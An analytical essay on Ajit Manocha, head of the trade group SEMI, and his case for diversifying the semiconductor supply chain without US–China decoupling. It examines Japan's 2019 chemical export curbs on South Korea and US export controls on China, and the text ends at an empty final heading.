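# Ajit Manocha on geopolitics, decoupling and the resilience of the semiconductor supply chain

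## Manocha, SEMI and the supply chain he describes

Ajit Manocha is the president and chief executive of SEMI, a global trade association whose members design chips, build the machines that make them and supply the materials. Chips, or semiconductors, run phones, cars, weapons and data centres. Making them involves many countries, and since the late 2010s governments, especially those of the United States and China, have treated control of chip production as a matter of national security. Manocha argues that no country can make chips alone, that governments should settle their security disputes together, and that production should spread to more regions while they keep trading with each other. He opposes decoupling, the deliberate separation of the US and Chinese supply chains.

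Manocha came to the job from manufacturing. He started as a research scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where he developed dry etching, a way of removing material from a silicon wafer with reactive gases instead of liquids. He later ran manufacturing at Philips/NXP and operations at Spansion, a maker of flash memory, and then became chief executive of GlobalFoundries, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). During those years he also chaired the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which speaks for US chipmakers. SEMI (2017) announced his appointment in February 2017, and he took over from Denny McGuirk on 1 March. He still held the post in October 2026, when Liu interviewed him at SEMICON West, SEMI's trade show in San Francisco, for *SEMI CEO sees US$3 trillion chip industry by 2035* (Liu, 2026). Manocha traces his liking for cooperation to Bell Labs.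 In *A Look at the Broad, Worldwide Impact SEMI Has*, a February 2026 podcast with Nenni (2026), he said he had found the laboratory's habit of "connect, collaborate, innovate" again at SEMI.

### What SEMI does and who pays for it

SEMI sets technical standards, runs the SEMICON trade shows, trains workers, publishes market statistics and lobbies governments. It says its network includes over 4,000 companies and 1.5 million professionals (SEMI, 2026). In 2017 it counted nearly 2,000 member companies. The two company counts may not be fully comparable, because the newer one covers companies that SEMI "connects". But Manocha has widened the association's scope beyond its core of equipment and materials suppliers.

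SEMI's money comes from the industry. Member companies pay dues, exhibitors pay for space at its shows, and subscribers buy market data, including a monthly tally of equipment sales that SEMI compiles from its members' figures.

In its July 2026 forecast, SEMI expected China to remain the largest destination for chipmaking equipment through 2028, ahead of Taiwan and South Korea. A full break between the US and Chinese industries would cut many SEMI members off from their biggest market. But building factories in more countries brings them orders, because each factory needs its own machines. SEMI also expected equipment spending outside the top three destinations to rise in 2027 and 2028, partly because of government incentives. Both parts of Manocha's position suit the companies that fund his office, so he is not a disinterested judge of what decoupling would cost, though he may still be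 right.

SEMI has both US and Chinese members, and Manocha told The Washington Times (2023) that it is neutral between the two sides. He said that members must comply with international trade rules, and that the association has a diplomatic role, "to bring industry to policymakers". Although SEMI is neutral among its members, it does take sides on policy. Manocha's official biography, SEMI's *Meet Ajit*, credits the association with supporting the US CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and with helping members through what it calls "export control barriers". Export controls are rules that require a government licence to sell a product or technology abroad, or forbid the sale. Calling them barriers suggests that SEMI favours trade, since a government that imposes them on security grounds would be unlikely to use that word.

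### One chip's route through the chain

To make a data-centre processor, engineers first lay out its circuits with specialised software and license some of the circuit blocks from other firms. US companies lead in design. LaRocca (2026), in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, put the 2025 chip sales of US-headquartered companies at $425 billion, or 53.4% of the world total, their highest share since 1984. For 2024, SIA (2025) put the shares at 50.4% for the United States, 21.1% for South Korea, 9.2% for the European Union, 8.2% for Japan, 6.5% for Taiwan and 4.5% for China.

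These shares are only a rough guide to who designs chips. They include companies that also run their own factories, and they assign every sale to the seller's home country, so if a Californian company designs a processor and a Taiwanese foundry makes it, the sale counts as American. Purchases of design software and licensed circuit blocks are more evenly spread. By SEMI's count, buyers in the Americas made about 42% of these purchases in the first quarter of 2026 and buyers in Asia outside Japan made about 39%, and the Asian purchases were growing faster.

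The finished design goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A fab depends on machines that very few companies can build. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern with light, deposition tools lay down thin films, etching tools cut them away, and ion implanters change how the silicon conducts. The Washington Times named the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, and Japan, home of Tokyo Electron, as the sellers of top-end equipment. The United States, home of Applied Materials and Lam Research, also sells such equipment. Demand for these companies' products is very strong. SEMI (2026) reported that worldwide equipment billings in the third quarter of 2026 were 45% higher than a year before.

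China buys more of this equipment than anyone else and makes a growing part of what it uses. In 2023 Manocha called it "an uphill battle" for companies to compete without high-precision tools. The 2025 data support him on lithography and less so on other tools. Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, found that Chinese toolmakers had steadily gained market share in ion implanters, deposition, etching and cleaning, but that lithography was still among their weakest segments and they had lost some ground in packaging and testing tools. The change is quicker inside China, where domestic tools made up roughly 35% of those in fabs in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to Wang (2026) in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*.

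The fab also needs materials: silicon wafers, gases, acids and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern. Japan is the leading supplier of the advanced chemicals. Ruberry (2026) noted in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that China has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. According to SEMI, the materials market totaled $73.2 billion in 2025. Taiwan bought $21.7 billion of that, China $15.6 billion and South Korea $11.2 billion, together about two thirds of the total.

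Those purchases are a fair sign of where the factories are. Taiwan and South Korea make most leading-edge chips, which are made with the newest and densest processes, and our processor would very likely be one of them. China is strongest in mature chips, which are made with older processes and go into cars, appliances and industrial machines. The Washington Times put China's share of the low-end chip market at 50% to 60% in 2023, without naming a source.

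After fabrication, a packaging plant cuts the wafer into single chips, mounts each one on a base, connects it and seals it. Most of this work happens in Asia. The 2026 edition of a database by SEMI and TechSearch International, a research firm, lists more than 820 packaging and testing plants worldwide, up from 750 in the previous edition, with the largest additions in China and Taiwan. Some of the additions may be older plants that the compilers had missed. The Washington Times described testing as mainly the business of US firms, which fits ownership better than location, since US firms also test abroad. The same article mentions that Micron, an American memory maker, had just begun to build a plant with a testing centre in India.

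Manocha told the newspaper in October 2023 that a chip travels 20,000 miles on this route from start to finish, and that "if one country sneezes, it causes a chain of disruption". The mileage is an illustration, and the distance varies by chip. His point about disruption holds for any chip whose route has a stage with only one or two suppliers, because a stoppage there halts the stages that follow.

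### Where a supplier is based and where it makes things

An SIA report of 9 October 2026 shows how much national shares like those above can mislead. *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) gives the report's main result. US chipmakers spend roughly $27 billion a year on equipment and materials, and 95% of that goes to companies headquartered in the United States, Europe or Japan, but only 68% of the goods come from factories in those regions.

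If a US company assembles an etching tool in Southeast Asia and sells it to a fab in Arizona, the purchase counts as domestic when classified by the supplier's headquarters. Classified by where the tool was made, it is an import from a region that can have its own floods, strikes and trade disputes. The gap between the two percentages means that at least $7 billion of the yearly purchases come from American, European or Japanese suppliers but are made elsewhere. A government that checked only the nationality of suppliers would conclude that US chipmakers had almost no exposure outside allied countries.

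The SIA's members buy these goods and stand to lose if Washington restricts or taxes the imports, so the association has a reason to publicise the gap. The finding is still good evidence for Manocha's description of the industry, since production is more scattered than ownership suggests, even among companies from friendly countries. It also counts against any plan to secure supply by picking the right companies, because a trusted supplier may depend on a factory in a place the buyer never considered.

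### Manocha's position in its parts

Manocha said in 2023, at SEMICON Southeast Asia in Penang, that SEMI's motto is "pro-global supply chain, pro-industry, pro multilateral policies", according to Tech Wire Asia's *Chip nationalism is a 'blessing,' SEMI CEO says*.

Manocha puts the global supply chain first because of the interdependence he described to The Washington Times. He argues that no country could manage every stage, and that the remedy for depending on a few places is to add others. Taken alone, his remark about sneezing could instead support bringing every stage home, since it implies that another country's trouble can stop a nation's factories.

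This is why he welcomes policies that might seem to threaten a global chain. Asked in Penang about "chip nationalisation", the drive by governments to secure chip production at home or among allies, he called it "a blessing". He said countries had learned that they needed more self-reliance, and that more hubs would make the industry less dependent on the few it had. He also argued that an industry on its way to $1 trillion in yearly revenue, which he expected around 2030, could afford some duplication. By October 2026, he told Liu, the industry had passed that figure, several years early.

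"Multilateral policies" are rules that the main supplier countries agree on together, rather than rules that one country imposes alone. In 2023, while the United States was tightening its export controls on China, Manocha said he had once wanted governments to stay out of the sector but now wanted them involved, working together on security problems without disrupting supply.

Manocha's opposition to full decoupling follows from his other views, since a supply chain that shuts out either the largest buyer of equipment or the leading chip designers is not global. Neither of the 2023 interviews quotes him using the word "decoupling"; The Washington Times listed it among the industry's risks in its own words. The headline of Liu's October 2026 interview, in which "trusted partners" are reshaping the supply chain, hints at a later change in emphasis. An editor may have chosen the phrase, but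 it fits a chain among allies better than the one in Manocha's formula.

### How diversification differs from decoupling

Regional diversification means building the same kind of capacity in more places while those places continue to trade with each other. Decoupling can involve the same factories, but it restricts trade between those places.

In a hypothetical example, two regions, East and West, each need 100 units of a part every month, and each has a plant that can make 150. A fire then closes East's plant. If the regions trade, West can run its plant at full capacity and ship 50 units to East, which gets by on half its normal supply. If trade is banned, East gets nothing and West makes only the 100 units it needs. The ban makes West no safer, and West loses the income from selling to East. West's government might still accept that loss if the part goes into weapons, because keeping it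 from East may be the purpose of the ban.

The difference grows with the number of stages. Suppose a chip needs six stages, two regions each have one plant for every stage, and each plant has a 5% chance of being out of action in a given month. A region that works alone can complete the chip only if all six of its plants are running, a probability of 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If the regions trade and each plant can serve both, a stage fails only when both of its plants are down, a 0.25% chance, and the probability of completing the chip rises to about 98.5%. The true advantage is smaller, because real plants rarely have enough spare capacity to serve two regions and a war or an earthquake can close several at once.

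Both calculations also assume that West keeps shipping after the fire. But a government facing a chip shortage at home may order its plants to stop exporting, which would leave the two regions as separate as if they had decoupled years before. Extra factories cannot prevent this, and only an agreement that governments keep to during a shortage can, so Manocha's call for more hubs depends on his call for multilateral policy.

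## Japan's 2019 export restrictions on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan made it harder for its companies to sell three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, whose factories had few other suppliers. Manocha says SEMI helped contain the damage, so the dispute is a test of his claim that the association plays a diplomatic role.

### What Japan changed

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced the new rules on 1 July 2019, and they took effect three days later. The Washington Times, which published Manocha's account, wrongly dates them to 2018. METI's chronology lists the first licence under the rules on 8 August 2019. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023), in *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea*, counted 44 months from the restrictions to their end in March 2023, which also places their start in July 2019.

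The restricted chemicals were photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which etches and cleans wafers) and fluorinated polyimide (a material for display screens). Japanese exporters had been able to obtain a bulk licence, which normally covers all shipments of a product to a country for three years, but now they needed a licence for each shipment. *The South Korea-Japan Trade Dispute in Context* (Goodman, Kim and VerWey, 2019) reported industry fears that a licence might take three months. According to AnandTech's *Japan’s Ministry Approves Shipments of Industrial Chemicals to South Korea*, South Korean manufacturers typically held only one to two months' stock because the chemicals are toxic and hard to store. A slow review could therefore have stopped production before the first delivery arrived.

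On 2 August Japan also decided to drop South Korea from its "white list" of countries that get simplified export licensing. CISTEC (2019), a Japanese centre for export-control information, pointed out that no further goods would need individual licences, although the decision sounded like a large escalation.

METI said that export controls depend on trust between countries and that it wanted to track chemicals that could be used in weapons of mass destruction. It denied that the restrictions were meant as punishment. The 2024 article *Securitizing High-Technology Industries* says more bluntly that Japan accused South Korea of illegally re-exporting strategic materials to countries such as North Korea and Iran. But the announcement followed South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese firms to compensate people forced to work during the war, according to BSS's same-day report, *Japan restricts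 chip, smartphone materials exports to South Korea* (2019). Tokyo considers the matter of compensation closed. Seoul called the restrictions retaliation for the rulings.

Estimates of South Korea's dependence on Japan vary with what is counted. The table compares import shares from ITIF (2020), a US think tank, with 2018 customs data from *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023), the most detailed study of the dispute.

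| Chemical | Japan's share of South Korean imports, ITIF | Japan's share in 2018 customs data, Makioka and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 90% | 88% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 90% | 21% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 44% | 32% |

The two shares for polyimide differ largely because the customs category includes many products that Japan did not restrict. Neither share for hydrogen fluoride shows how hard it was to replace Japan's supply. China supplied 63% of South Korea's imports in 2018, but chipmakers wanted Japan's high-purity grade because it raises the proportion of working chips on each wafer.

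### Manocha's account and SEMI's record from 2019

Manocha told The Washington Times in 2023 that he had advised South Korea not to retaliate and had advised Japan on how to limit the impact. As a result, he said, "we got the export control process down to 30 days". The newspaper described SEMI as a "backdoor channel" and said that South Korean chip output was not affected.

SEMI's 2019 publications confirm that it was involved from the start. In a July statement, SEMI said it had consulted its board, assembled a response team with its regional presidents in both countries, and warned Japanese and South Korean officials that the chip industry would suffer most if the dispute grew. Manocha said at the time that SEMI was encouraging the two governments "to resolve their differences". On 23 July SEMI and five American trade associations wrote to both trade ministers, asking them to avoid escalation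 and criticising "non-transparent and unilateral changes in export control policies" (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2019). They also asked all countries to take a multilateral approach to such changes, so this part of Manocha's position predates the 2023 interviews by four years.

In an autumn post on SEMI's website, Mike Russo, then its head of advocacy, wrote that the association had engaged both governments early to make sure Japan considered members' interests when it wrote and applied the rules. At the end of the year he added that it had "worked to prevent a retaliatory escalation" by South Korea's trade ministry. He did not mention 30 days in either post.

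Japan's cabinet approved removing South Korea from the white list ten days after the joint letter. METI had invited public comments on the removal, and Goodman and colleagues note that 95% of the 40,666 responses supported it. Several objectors warned of harm to Japan's own chemical suppliers. SEMI could not stop the rules, so if it influenced Tokyo, it influenced how officials applied them.

### Was it 30 days?

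METI announced the first individual licence 35 days after the rules took effect. An exporter that applied a few days into July would have waited about 30 days, so Manocha's figure is plausible for that shipment. It is well below the three months the industry feared. By the end of August, METI had approved sales of photoresist and hydrogen fluoride.

It is harder to show that SEMI shortened the licensing time. SEMI said in its July statement that the Japanese government had already assured member companies that licensing would have minimal impact on them, so METI may simply have kept its promise. SEMI could still have helped by telling officials how little stock the factories held, but no public record from 2019 links the pace of licensing to its advice.

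Fast approvals also did little for hydrogen fluoride, the chemical that worried chipmakers most. Makioka and Zhang compared Japan's sales of the three chemicals to South Korea with its sales of other goods and to other countries, from January 2017 to May 2021. They estimate that the controls cut hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 87.9% in value and 97.5% in quantity. Their estimate for the second half of 2019 alone implies that the quantity fell more than 99% from its 2017 level. The abruptness of the fall suggests that licensing caused it, since buyers could hardly have changed suppliers within weeks. Exports of photoresist and polyimide did not fall.

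### Why the factories kept running

South Korean chipmakers seem to have escaped serious losses. Asia Economy's *One Year After Japan's Export Restrictions* (2020) reported no major damage after twelve months, and Makioka and Zhang found no noticeable break in the country's chip exports. They also found a 54.7% drop in South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands, and suggest that factories short of chemicals may have needed fewer machines. That link is weak, because a Dutch machine cost about $17 million on average in 2018, so a few postponed orders can change the total, and the drop had disappeared by 2021.

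The narrow scope of the rules protected the factories more than diplomacy did. Among photoresists, Japan restricted only those for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits, and not those for ordinary mass production. South Korean buyers also stocked up. Photoresist imports from Japan spiked in July 2019, dipped for a few months and then recovered.

For hydrogen fluoride, by contrast, Taipei Times (2019) reported on 9 August that chipmakers were failing to find alternatives and could face major disruption within months. Existing stocks must have covered part of the gap before other suppliers took over. Makioka and Zhang estimate that South Korea's imports from the United States rose by 281.5% and those from Taiwan by 144.2%. The American increase replaced very little, because it started from about $0.6 million a year, against $73 million from Japan. Some of it may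 have been Japanese, since Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to the United States nearly doubled. Imports from Taiwan made more difference because they started from about $9 million in 2018.

South Korean producers also replaced some of the Japanese supply. In August 2019 the South Korean government named 100 strategic products and planned to spend 7.8 trillion won over seven years on making them at home. By September 2020 Samsung was using domestic hydrogen fluoride in part of its manufacturing. Because this took a year, it can't explain how the factories kept running in the autumn of 2019, but it does explain why Japan's sales stayed low afterwards.

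South Korea reduced its dependence on factories in Japan faster than its dependence on Japanese companies. For photoresist, Samsung turned to a plant in Belgium owned by a joint venture of JSR, a Japanese company, and IMEC, a Belgian research centre. Other Japanese suppliers expanded inside South Korea. Capital investment by four of their South Korean subsidiaries grew by an average of 55.6% between 2018 and 2019, while the parent companies' sales fell by 7.9% between 2019 and 2020. Four firms are a small sample, and the pandemic also affected sales. Still, the pattern fits a warning, reported by Taipei Times (2019) on 31 August, that the curbs could erode Japan's hold on the market.

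The limited scope of the rules, existing stocks and early export licences probably kept the factories running through 2019. After that, new suppliers made the factories' supply secure. Mediation may have sped up the early licences, but the trade data can be explained without it.

### South Korea did retaliate

Manocha's advice to Seoul had at most a brief effect. On 8 August, the day METI announced its first licence, South Korean officials postponed a plan to drop Japan from their own white list, but they announced it within a week. Seoul also decided that month to end GSOMIA, the two countries' military intelligence-sharing agreement. In September it tightened export controls on Japan and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Rees called the response "tit-for-tat" in *Tokyo and Seoul*, an abstract on SEMI's website.

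None of these measures cut off South Korea's memory chip exports, a step that would have spread the damage to electronics makers around the world. SEMI may have helped limit the retaliation, but Seoul had its own reason for restraint because South Korean companies depend on those sales. Washington applied the pressure over the intelligence agreement. Asia Times described strenuous American efforts to reconcile the two allies before South Korea decided in November to stay in the agreement.

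### The settlement

Japan first eased the rules for photoresists. On 20 December 2019, four days after officials from both countries met for talks on export controls, METI again allowed three-year licences for some photoresist sales. The other two chemicals still needed individual approval, according to Shilov's *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* (2019). In May 2020 a South Korean trade official said that licensed exports had run for more than ten months without problems, according to Asia Economy's *Japan, Reveal Solutions for 3 Major Regulatory Items and Whitelist*. He had an incentive to describe the trade as smooth because he was arguing that Japan no longer had grounds for the restrictions. Japan did not lift them, and Seoul revived its WTO complaint in June, according to Moon's *Met Japan's demands, explained 'faithfully and sufficiently'*.

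In March 2023, after three days of talks, METI concluded that South Korea had improved its export-control system, and Seoul agreed to withdraw its complaint, according to METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023). Japan restored bulk licences for all three chemicals on 23 March. South Korea returned Japan to its white list in April, and Japan did the same for South Korea in July. In its record, METI credits work between the two governments and does not mention any industry body.

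By then the old licences mattered less. Hwang reported in *Japan's Export Controls Hold Steady* that, according to South Korean trade association figures, Japan's share of imports in the first year of the dispute fell by 33 percentage points for hydrogen fluoride but only 6 for photoresist, and stayed above 90% for polyimide. When the 2023 talks began, the South Korean chip industry expected no major immediate change because companies had already diversified, according to Asia Economy's *Negotiations on Lifting Korea-Japan Export Restrictions*. This supports Manocha's case for having more suppliers, but also shows that diversification can be uneven even when a government pays for it.

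### Allies and rivals

Conditions in 2019 favoured SEMI. Both governments were American allies, and Washington wanted the dispute to end. Japan said it was concerned about where the chemicals ended up, which it could check while still selling them, so advice on faster licensing was compatible with METI's stated aim. SEMI had members on both sides and could tell officials facts about stocks and deadlines that they might otherwise have missed. Neither government had to concede anything on wartime labour to act on this information.

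When a government restricts exports to a strategic rival, its purpose may be to deny the rival the product, as with US controls on advanced chips for China. A mediator who proposes quicker approvals is then asking the government to abandon its policy, and information about how much the buyer will suffer may even encourage the government to keep it.

Japan's later dealings with China are a closer guide to such cases. In December 2025, Asia Economy's *The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared* reported signs that Japan had effectively halted photoresist shipments to China. The next month, China restricted exports to Japan of goods with civilian and military uses, apparently in response to the Japanese prime minister's remarks about a possible conflict over Taiwan. South Korea's president was cautious about intervening between the two countries. According to The Korea Times (2026), his government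 met semiconductor officials and began reviewing whether South Korea could replace the Japanese imports that China's curbs might affect.

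## US–China restrictions and the case for multilateral rules

Faster licensing eased Japan's dispute with South Korea, but it cannot settle a dispute over US controls meant to keep certain chips and machines out of China. Manocha wants governments to agree on such controls, and SEMI has argued since at least 2020 that controls the United States imposes alone hurt American companies without stopping China.

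### The restrictions since 2018

The first American chip tariffs on China began in 2018. The Washington Times dates them to 2017, but that year the US government only opened its investigation of Chinese trade practices. The table's entries for US export controls from October 2022 to December 2024 are based on a June 2026 briefing by ESD Alliance (2026), the SEMI group for makers of chip-design software.

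| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | United States | 25% tariff on Chinese chips, doubled to 50% in January 2025 |
| August 2020 | United States | Wider limits on selling Huawei chips that foreign fabs make with US technology |
| October 2022 | United States | Limits on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and on Americans' work for certain Chinese fabs |
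| August 2023 | China | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | United States | Controls on more chips, and licence rules for more countries |
| September 2024 | United States and allies | Parallel controls on advanced chipmaking equipment and quantum technology |
| December 2024 | United States | Controls on high-bandwidth memory (stacked chips that feed data to AI processors) and on more equipment and software |
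| December 2024 | China | Ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States |
| April 2025 | China | Licences for exports of seven rare earths |
| October 2025 | China | Limits on more rare earths and on refining technology, with stricter rules for foreign defence and chip companies |
| January 2026 | United States | 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, with exemptions |

Gallium goes into radio and power chips, and germanium into optical parts and some fast chips. China refines most of the world's supply of both.

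American export rules also apply outside the United States. They cover foreign products in which controlled American content exceeds 25% of the value, or 10% if the product is going to one of a few embargoed countries. They also cover some products that foreign factories make with American technology. For certain lithography machines the threshold is zero, so a single controlled American part brings the machine under the rules.

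After the two countries' presidents met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, China suspended its October rare-earth rules and its gallium and germanium ban for a year. The United States suspended, also for a year, a new rule that extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies. In June 2026, SEMI's policy staff listed an extension of the Busan agreement among the topics for leaders' meetings that autumn.

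The core US controls of 2022 to 2024 still applied in June 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, was also still part of the regulations. However, the Trump administration had announced that it would rescind the rule and had told officials not to enforce it. Congress was pushing for more controls, and a House committee had advanced 22 bills in a single session in April.

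In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs, according to SEMI's *Public Policy* page. The ruling did not affect the chip tariffs in the table, which rest on other laws.

### What Manocha has said about China and governments

In October 2023 Manocha told The Washington Times that Chinese chips were "one or two generations behind the U.S." Weeks earlier, Huawei had released a phone with a Chinese-made 5G chip that surprised American officials. Analysts identified it as a 7-nanometre chip. Apple was then introducing phones with 3-nanometre chips, about two generations ahead, so Manocha's estimate was reasonable, if a little generous to China.

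In the same interview he approved of recent visits to Beijing by Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. He supported the visits for the same reason he had come to want governments involved in the sector ("Now, I want them in!"), which was to get them talking to each other.

On Bloomberg's *Daybreak Asia*, Manocha was more critical of the controls. The fullest account is a paraphrase in *Global Semiconductor Industry Outlook*, a post by the parts vendor UTMEL, so the wording may not be his. The post is undated, but his figure of about $600 billion for the industry's yearly sales suggests 2023. According to UTMEL, he said the United States had historically tried to keep China two generations behind the leading edge, and that China was now acting in its own interest. He said SEMI members that lost business were generally unhappy, while those that saw the controls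 as multilateral were generally content. Companies would not complain about restrictions that protected national security, he said, but many could not always see how the controls did so.

By 2025 tariffs had become the more urgent subject. That April, while the US government investigated whether chip imports threatened national security, Manocha and Joe Stockunas, the president of SEMI Americas, met administration officials and members of Congress to ask what would come next. In October Manocha opened SEMICON West in Phoenix. According to LaRont (2025), in *SEMICON West*, he said the industry must not let geopolitical tension paralyse it, but must be vigilant about supply disruptions and plan for them. 3D InCites reported that he also said geopolitical problems come and go, and that no single company or country can overcome them.

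Two days after the speech, China announced its wider rare-earth rules. The Busan truce a few weeks later fits his view that such problems pass, but the American controls fit it badly because two administrations from opposing parties have kept and extended most of them.

### Neutrality and "American AI leadership"

The DIGITIMES interviews are weak evidence that Manocha's views changed. The headline of Liu and Chen's October 2025 interview, *SEMI president says semiconductor future extends beyond US-China rivalry*, is close to his position in 2023. The phrase "trusted partners" also comes from a headline, the one on Liu's interview a year later.

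SEMI's lobbying in Washington is a better guide. Its 2026 US policy strategy, *Securing the Semiconductor Supply Chain to Enable American AI Leadership*, calls for coordination with allies and for narrow, multilateral export controls. In SEMI's announcement, Manocha said, without naming China, that America's ability "to maintain leadership" in chips would depend on clear and predictable policy.

A few years earlier Cooney, then SEMI's head of advocacy, had described the association differently, calling it "pro-supply chain, pro-industry and country neutral" in *SEMI Focus on Public Policy*. He was explaining why SEMI had sent the US government comments on the October 2022 controls, and he insisted that the filing was not a retreat from free trade. He evidently expected some readers to think that SEMI had taken a side.

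However, SEMI was appealing to American interests before the 2026 strategy, as one would expect of a lobby group asking American officials to loosen a rule. In August 2020, SEMI (2020) warned that new controls would "ultimately undermine U.S. national security interests" by harming the industry in the United States. When Washington widened its controls in October 2023, SEMI (2023) said it appreciated that a strong US chip sector was central to national security, but pointed to "the risks of unilateral and broad controls".

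SEMI has become more supportive of the policies themselves. Its trade principles include reducing and eliminating tariffs, but when the White House announced the advanced-chip tariff in January 2026, SEMI (2026) said it was "encouraged" by the targeted approach. A month earlier, it had advised the Commerce Department on a programme to export complete American AI systems and recommended admitting "vetted foreign entities" to strengthen the supply chains of allies and partners. In July 2026, two SEMI executives wrote that SEMI's members "ardently support" the administration's efforts to ensure American leadership in AI, though this can hardly be true of all its members, since some are Chinese.

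SEMI is therefore still neutral about who may join, but what it tells the US government is much less neutral. Manocha's own statements have changed less, though he put his name to the announcement of the strategy.

His call for multilateral rules was also less neutral than it sounds. The formal multilateral body for controls on sensitive technology is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries. It decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so it is very unlikely to adopt the controls Washington wants. In September 2024, the United States and its allies coordinated their own rules outside it. In practice, multilateral controls on chip technology are agreements among the countries that sell it to restrict China. The kind of cooperation he asked for in 2023 could therefore lead to a supply chain of "trusted partners".

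### Do foreign rivals take the sales?

SEMI argues that unilateral controls let foreign competitors take sales from American companies, reduce American research by cutting the revenue that funds it, and lead China to build substitutes. It made much of this argument in a November 2020 filing to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Joe Pasetti, then SEMI's head of public policy, summarised it in SEMI's *Bureau of Industry and Security*. SEMI argued that most chipmaking technology is widely available outside the United States, so an American ban would threaten America's lead without keeping the technology from China. It asked officials not to impose controls before other supplier countries had agreed to them, and to prefer rules aimed at particular users or uses. On its *Trade & Export Control* page, SEMI still makes the same case against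 restricting goods that foreign companies can replace.

Other business groups report that the first claim has come true. The US-China Business Council (USCBC) told the bureau that foreign competitors had increased their sales to China while American exporters waited for licences. A November 2024 report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024) describes a "design-out" of American tools, in which Chinese fabs choose equipment from China or third countries so that Washington cannot cut them off. Both accounts date from after the October 2022 controls.

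In 2022, the United States set out to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced chips, according to the Commerce Department announcement quoted in *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023). The Biden administration argued that the chips could strengthen China's military. For someone who accepts that aim, a Japanese company's sale to a Chinese fab is a reason to bring Japan into the controls, and the United States has done much of this. It persuaded or pressed Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their own exports, and its content rules apply directly to many foreign-made machines.

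How much American companies lose to rivals therefore depends on the machine. Only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which leading-edge fabs need, and the Dutch government has never allowed their sale to China. SEMI's objection is much stronger for etching and cleaning tools, which have several suppliers in Japan, South Korea and China. SEMI still supports controls that more countries share, and if other countries adopted the American controls in full, Chinese fabs would have fewer suppliers than under unilateral rules.

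### Does lost revenue cut research?

SIA argued in its comments on the October 2022 rules that competitors not subject to the controls could invest in research and overtake the companies that had to obey them. To give a sense of scale, Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, reported revenue of about $28.4 billion in its 2025 financial year, about 30% of it from China, and spent about $3.6 billion, or 12.6% of revenue, on research.

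In October 2025 Applied Materials estimated that the American rule on subsidiaries, which Washington later suspended, would cost it about $600 million in sales over the following financial year. If the company kept spending the same share of revenue on research, that loss would cut its research budget by about $75 million, or 2%. Losing all its Chinese sales, about $8.5 billion, would cut the budget by roughly $1.1 billion, or 30%. The argument that lost sales reduce research is therefore fairly weak against a single narrow control but strong against full decoupling.

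Applied Materials has not yet made the predicted cuts to research spending. Its spending rose from about $2.8 billion in 2022 to $3.6 billion in 2025, despite several rounds of controls and a fall in China's share of its revenue from 37% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. It might have spent more without the controls. The steep rise in equipment billings in 2026 suggests that demand for AI chips has made up for lost Chinese sales across the industry. At SEMICON West 2025, Clark Tseng, SEMI's director of market intelligence, named a slowdown in AI investment as the biggest risk to the equipment market, according to SEMI's *geopolitics* page. Such a slowdown would make the loss of Chinese customers hurt toolmakers much more.

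### Does China build substitutes?

The industry's best evidence on this point is the quick rise in domestic tools that Wang reported at Chinese fabs. A fab manager who fears losing access to American parts has good reason to try a Chinese machine, even a worse one, and each trial helps the Chinese supplier improve.

But China wanted its own toolmakers long before 2022. It made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in the 2010s, and UTMEL paraphrases Manocha as saying he was not surprised by its progress because it had been working on the problem for years. The controls probably sped up a programme that would have existed anyway.

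The security case for controls rests on lithography, where Tavenner found Chinese toolmakers still weak even as they gained ground in etching and deposition. Without the best lithography machines, a fab can still print fine circuits by exposing each layer several times, but this costs more and ruins more chips. China is therefore replacing foreign tools more slowly in lithography, where controls do the most to stop advanced chips, than in etching and deposition. That pattern favours narrow controls on the machines that are hardest to make, which is close to what SEMI asks for.

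Controls are hard to keep narrow, though. After Chinese fabs turned to repeated exposures on older machines, Washington's December 2024 rules covered the software needed for the technique. Each workaround gives officials a reason to restrict more ordinary products that more foreign suppliers sell, until SEMI's objection about replaceable goods applies again.

### China's access to AI chips

The United States has been less consistent on AI chips than on chipmaking tools. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for Nvidia's H20, a processor Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. ChinaTalk's *Trump's Semis Trade Policy*, a podcast from that month, discussed loopholes in the ban and whether tariffs would make the controls on chipmaking tools harder to enforce. By that summer the administration had agreed to let H20 sales resume, and in December it said it would allow sales of the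 much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

The January 2026 tariff then imposed a 25% charge on such chips when they passed through the United States on their way to China. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's processors.

These reversals make Manocha's complaint about unclear security reasons more persuasive. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell freely in April, officials needed to explain why a stronger chip was acceptable in December at a price. A defender of the controls could answer that the best processors remained off limits and that selling older ones keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But that argument supports managed trade, which is closer to SEMI's position than to the original case for blocking sales.

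### What SEMI's members stand to lose

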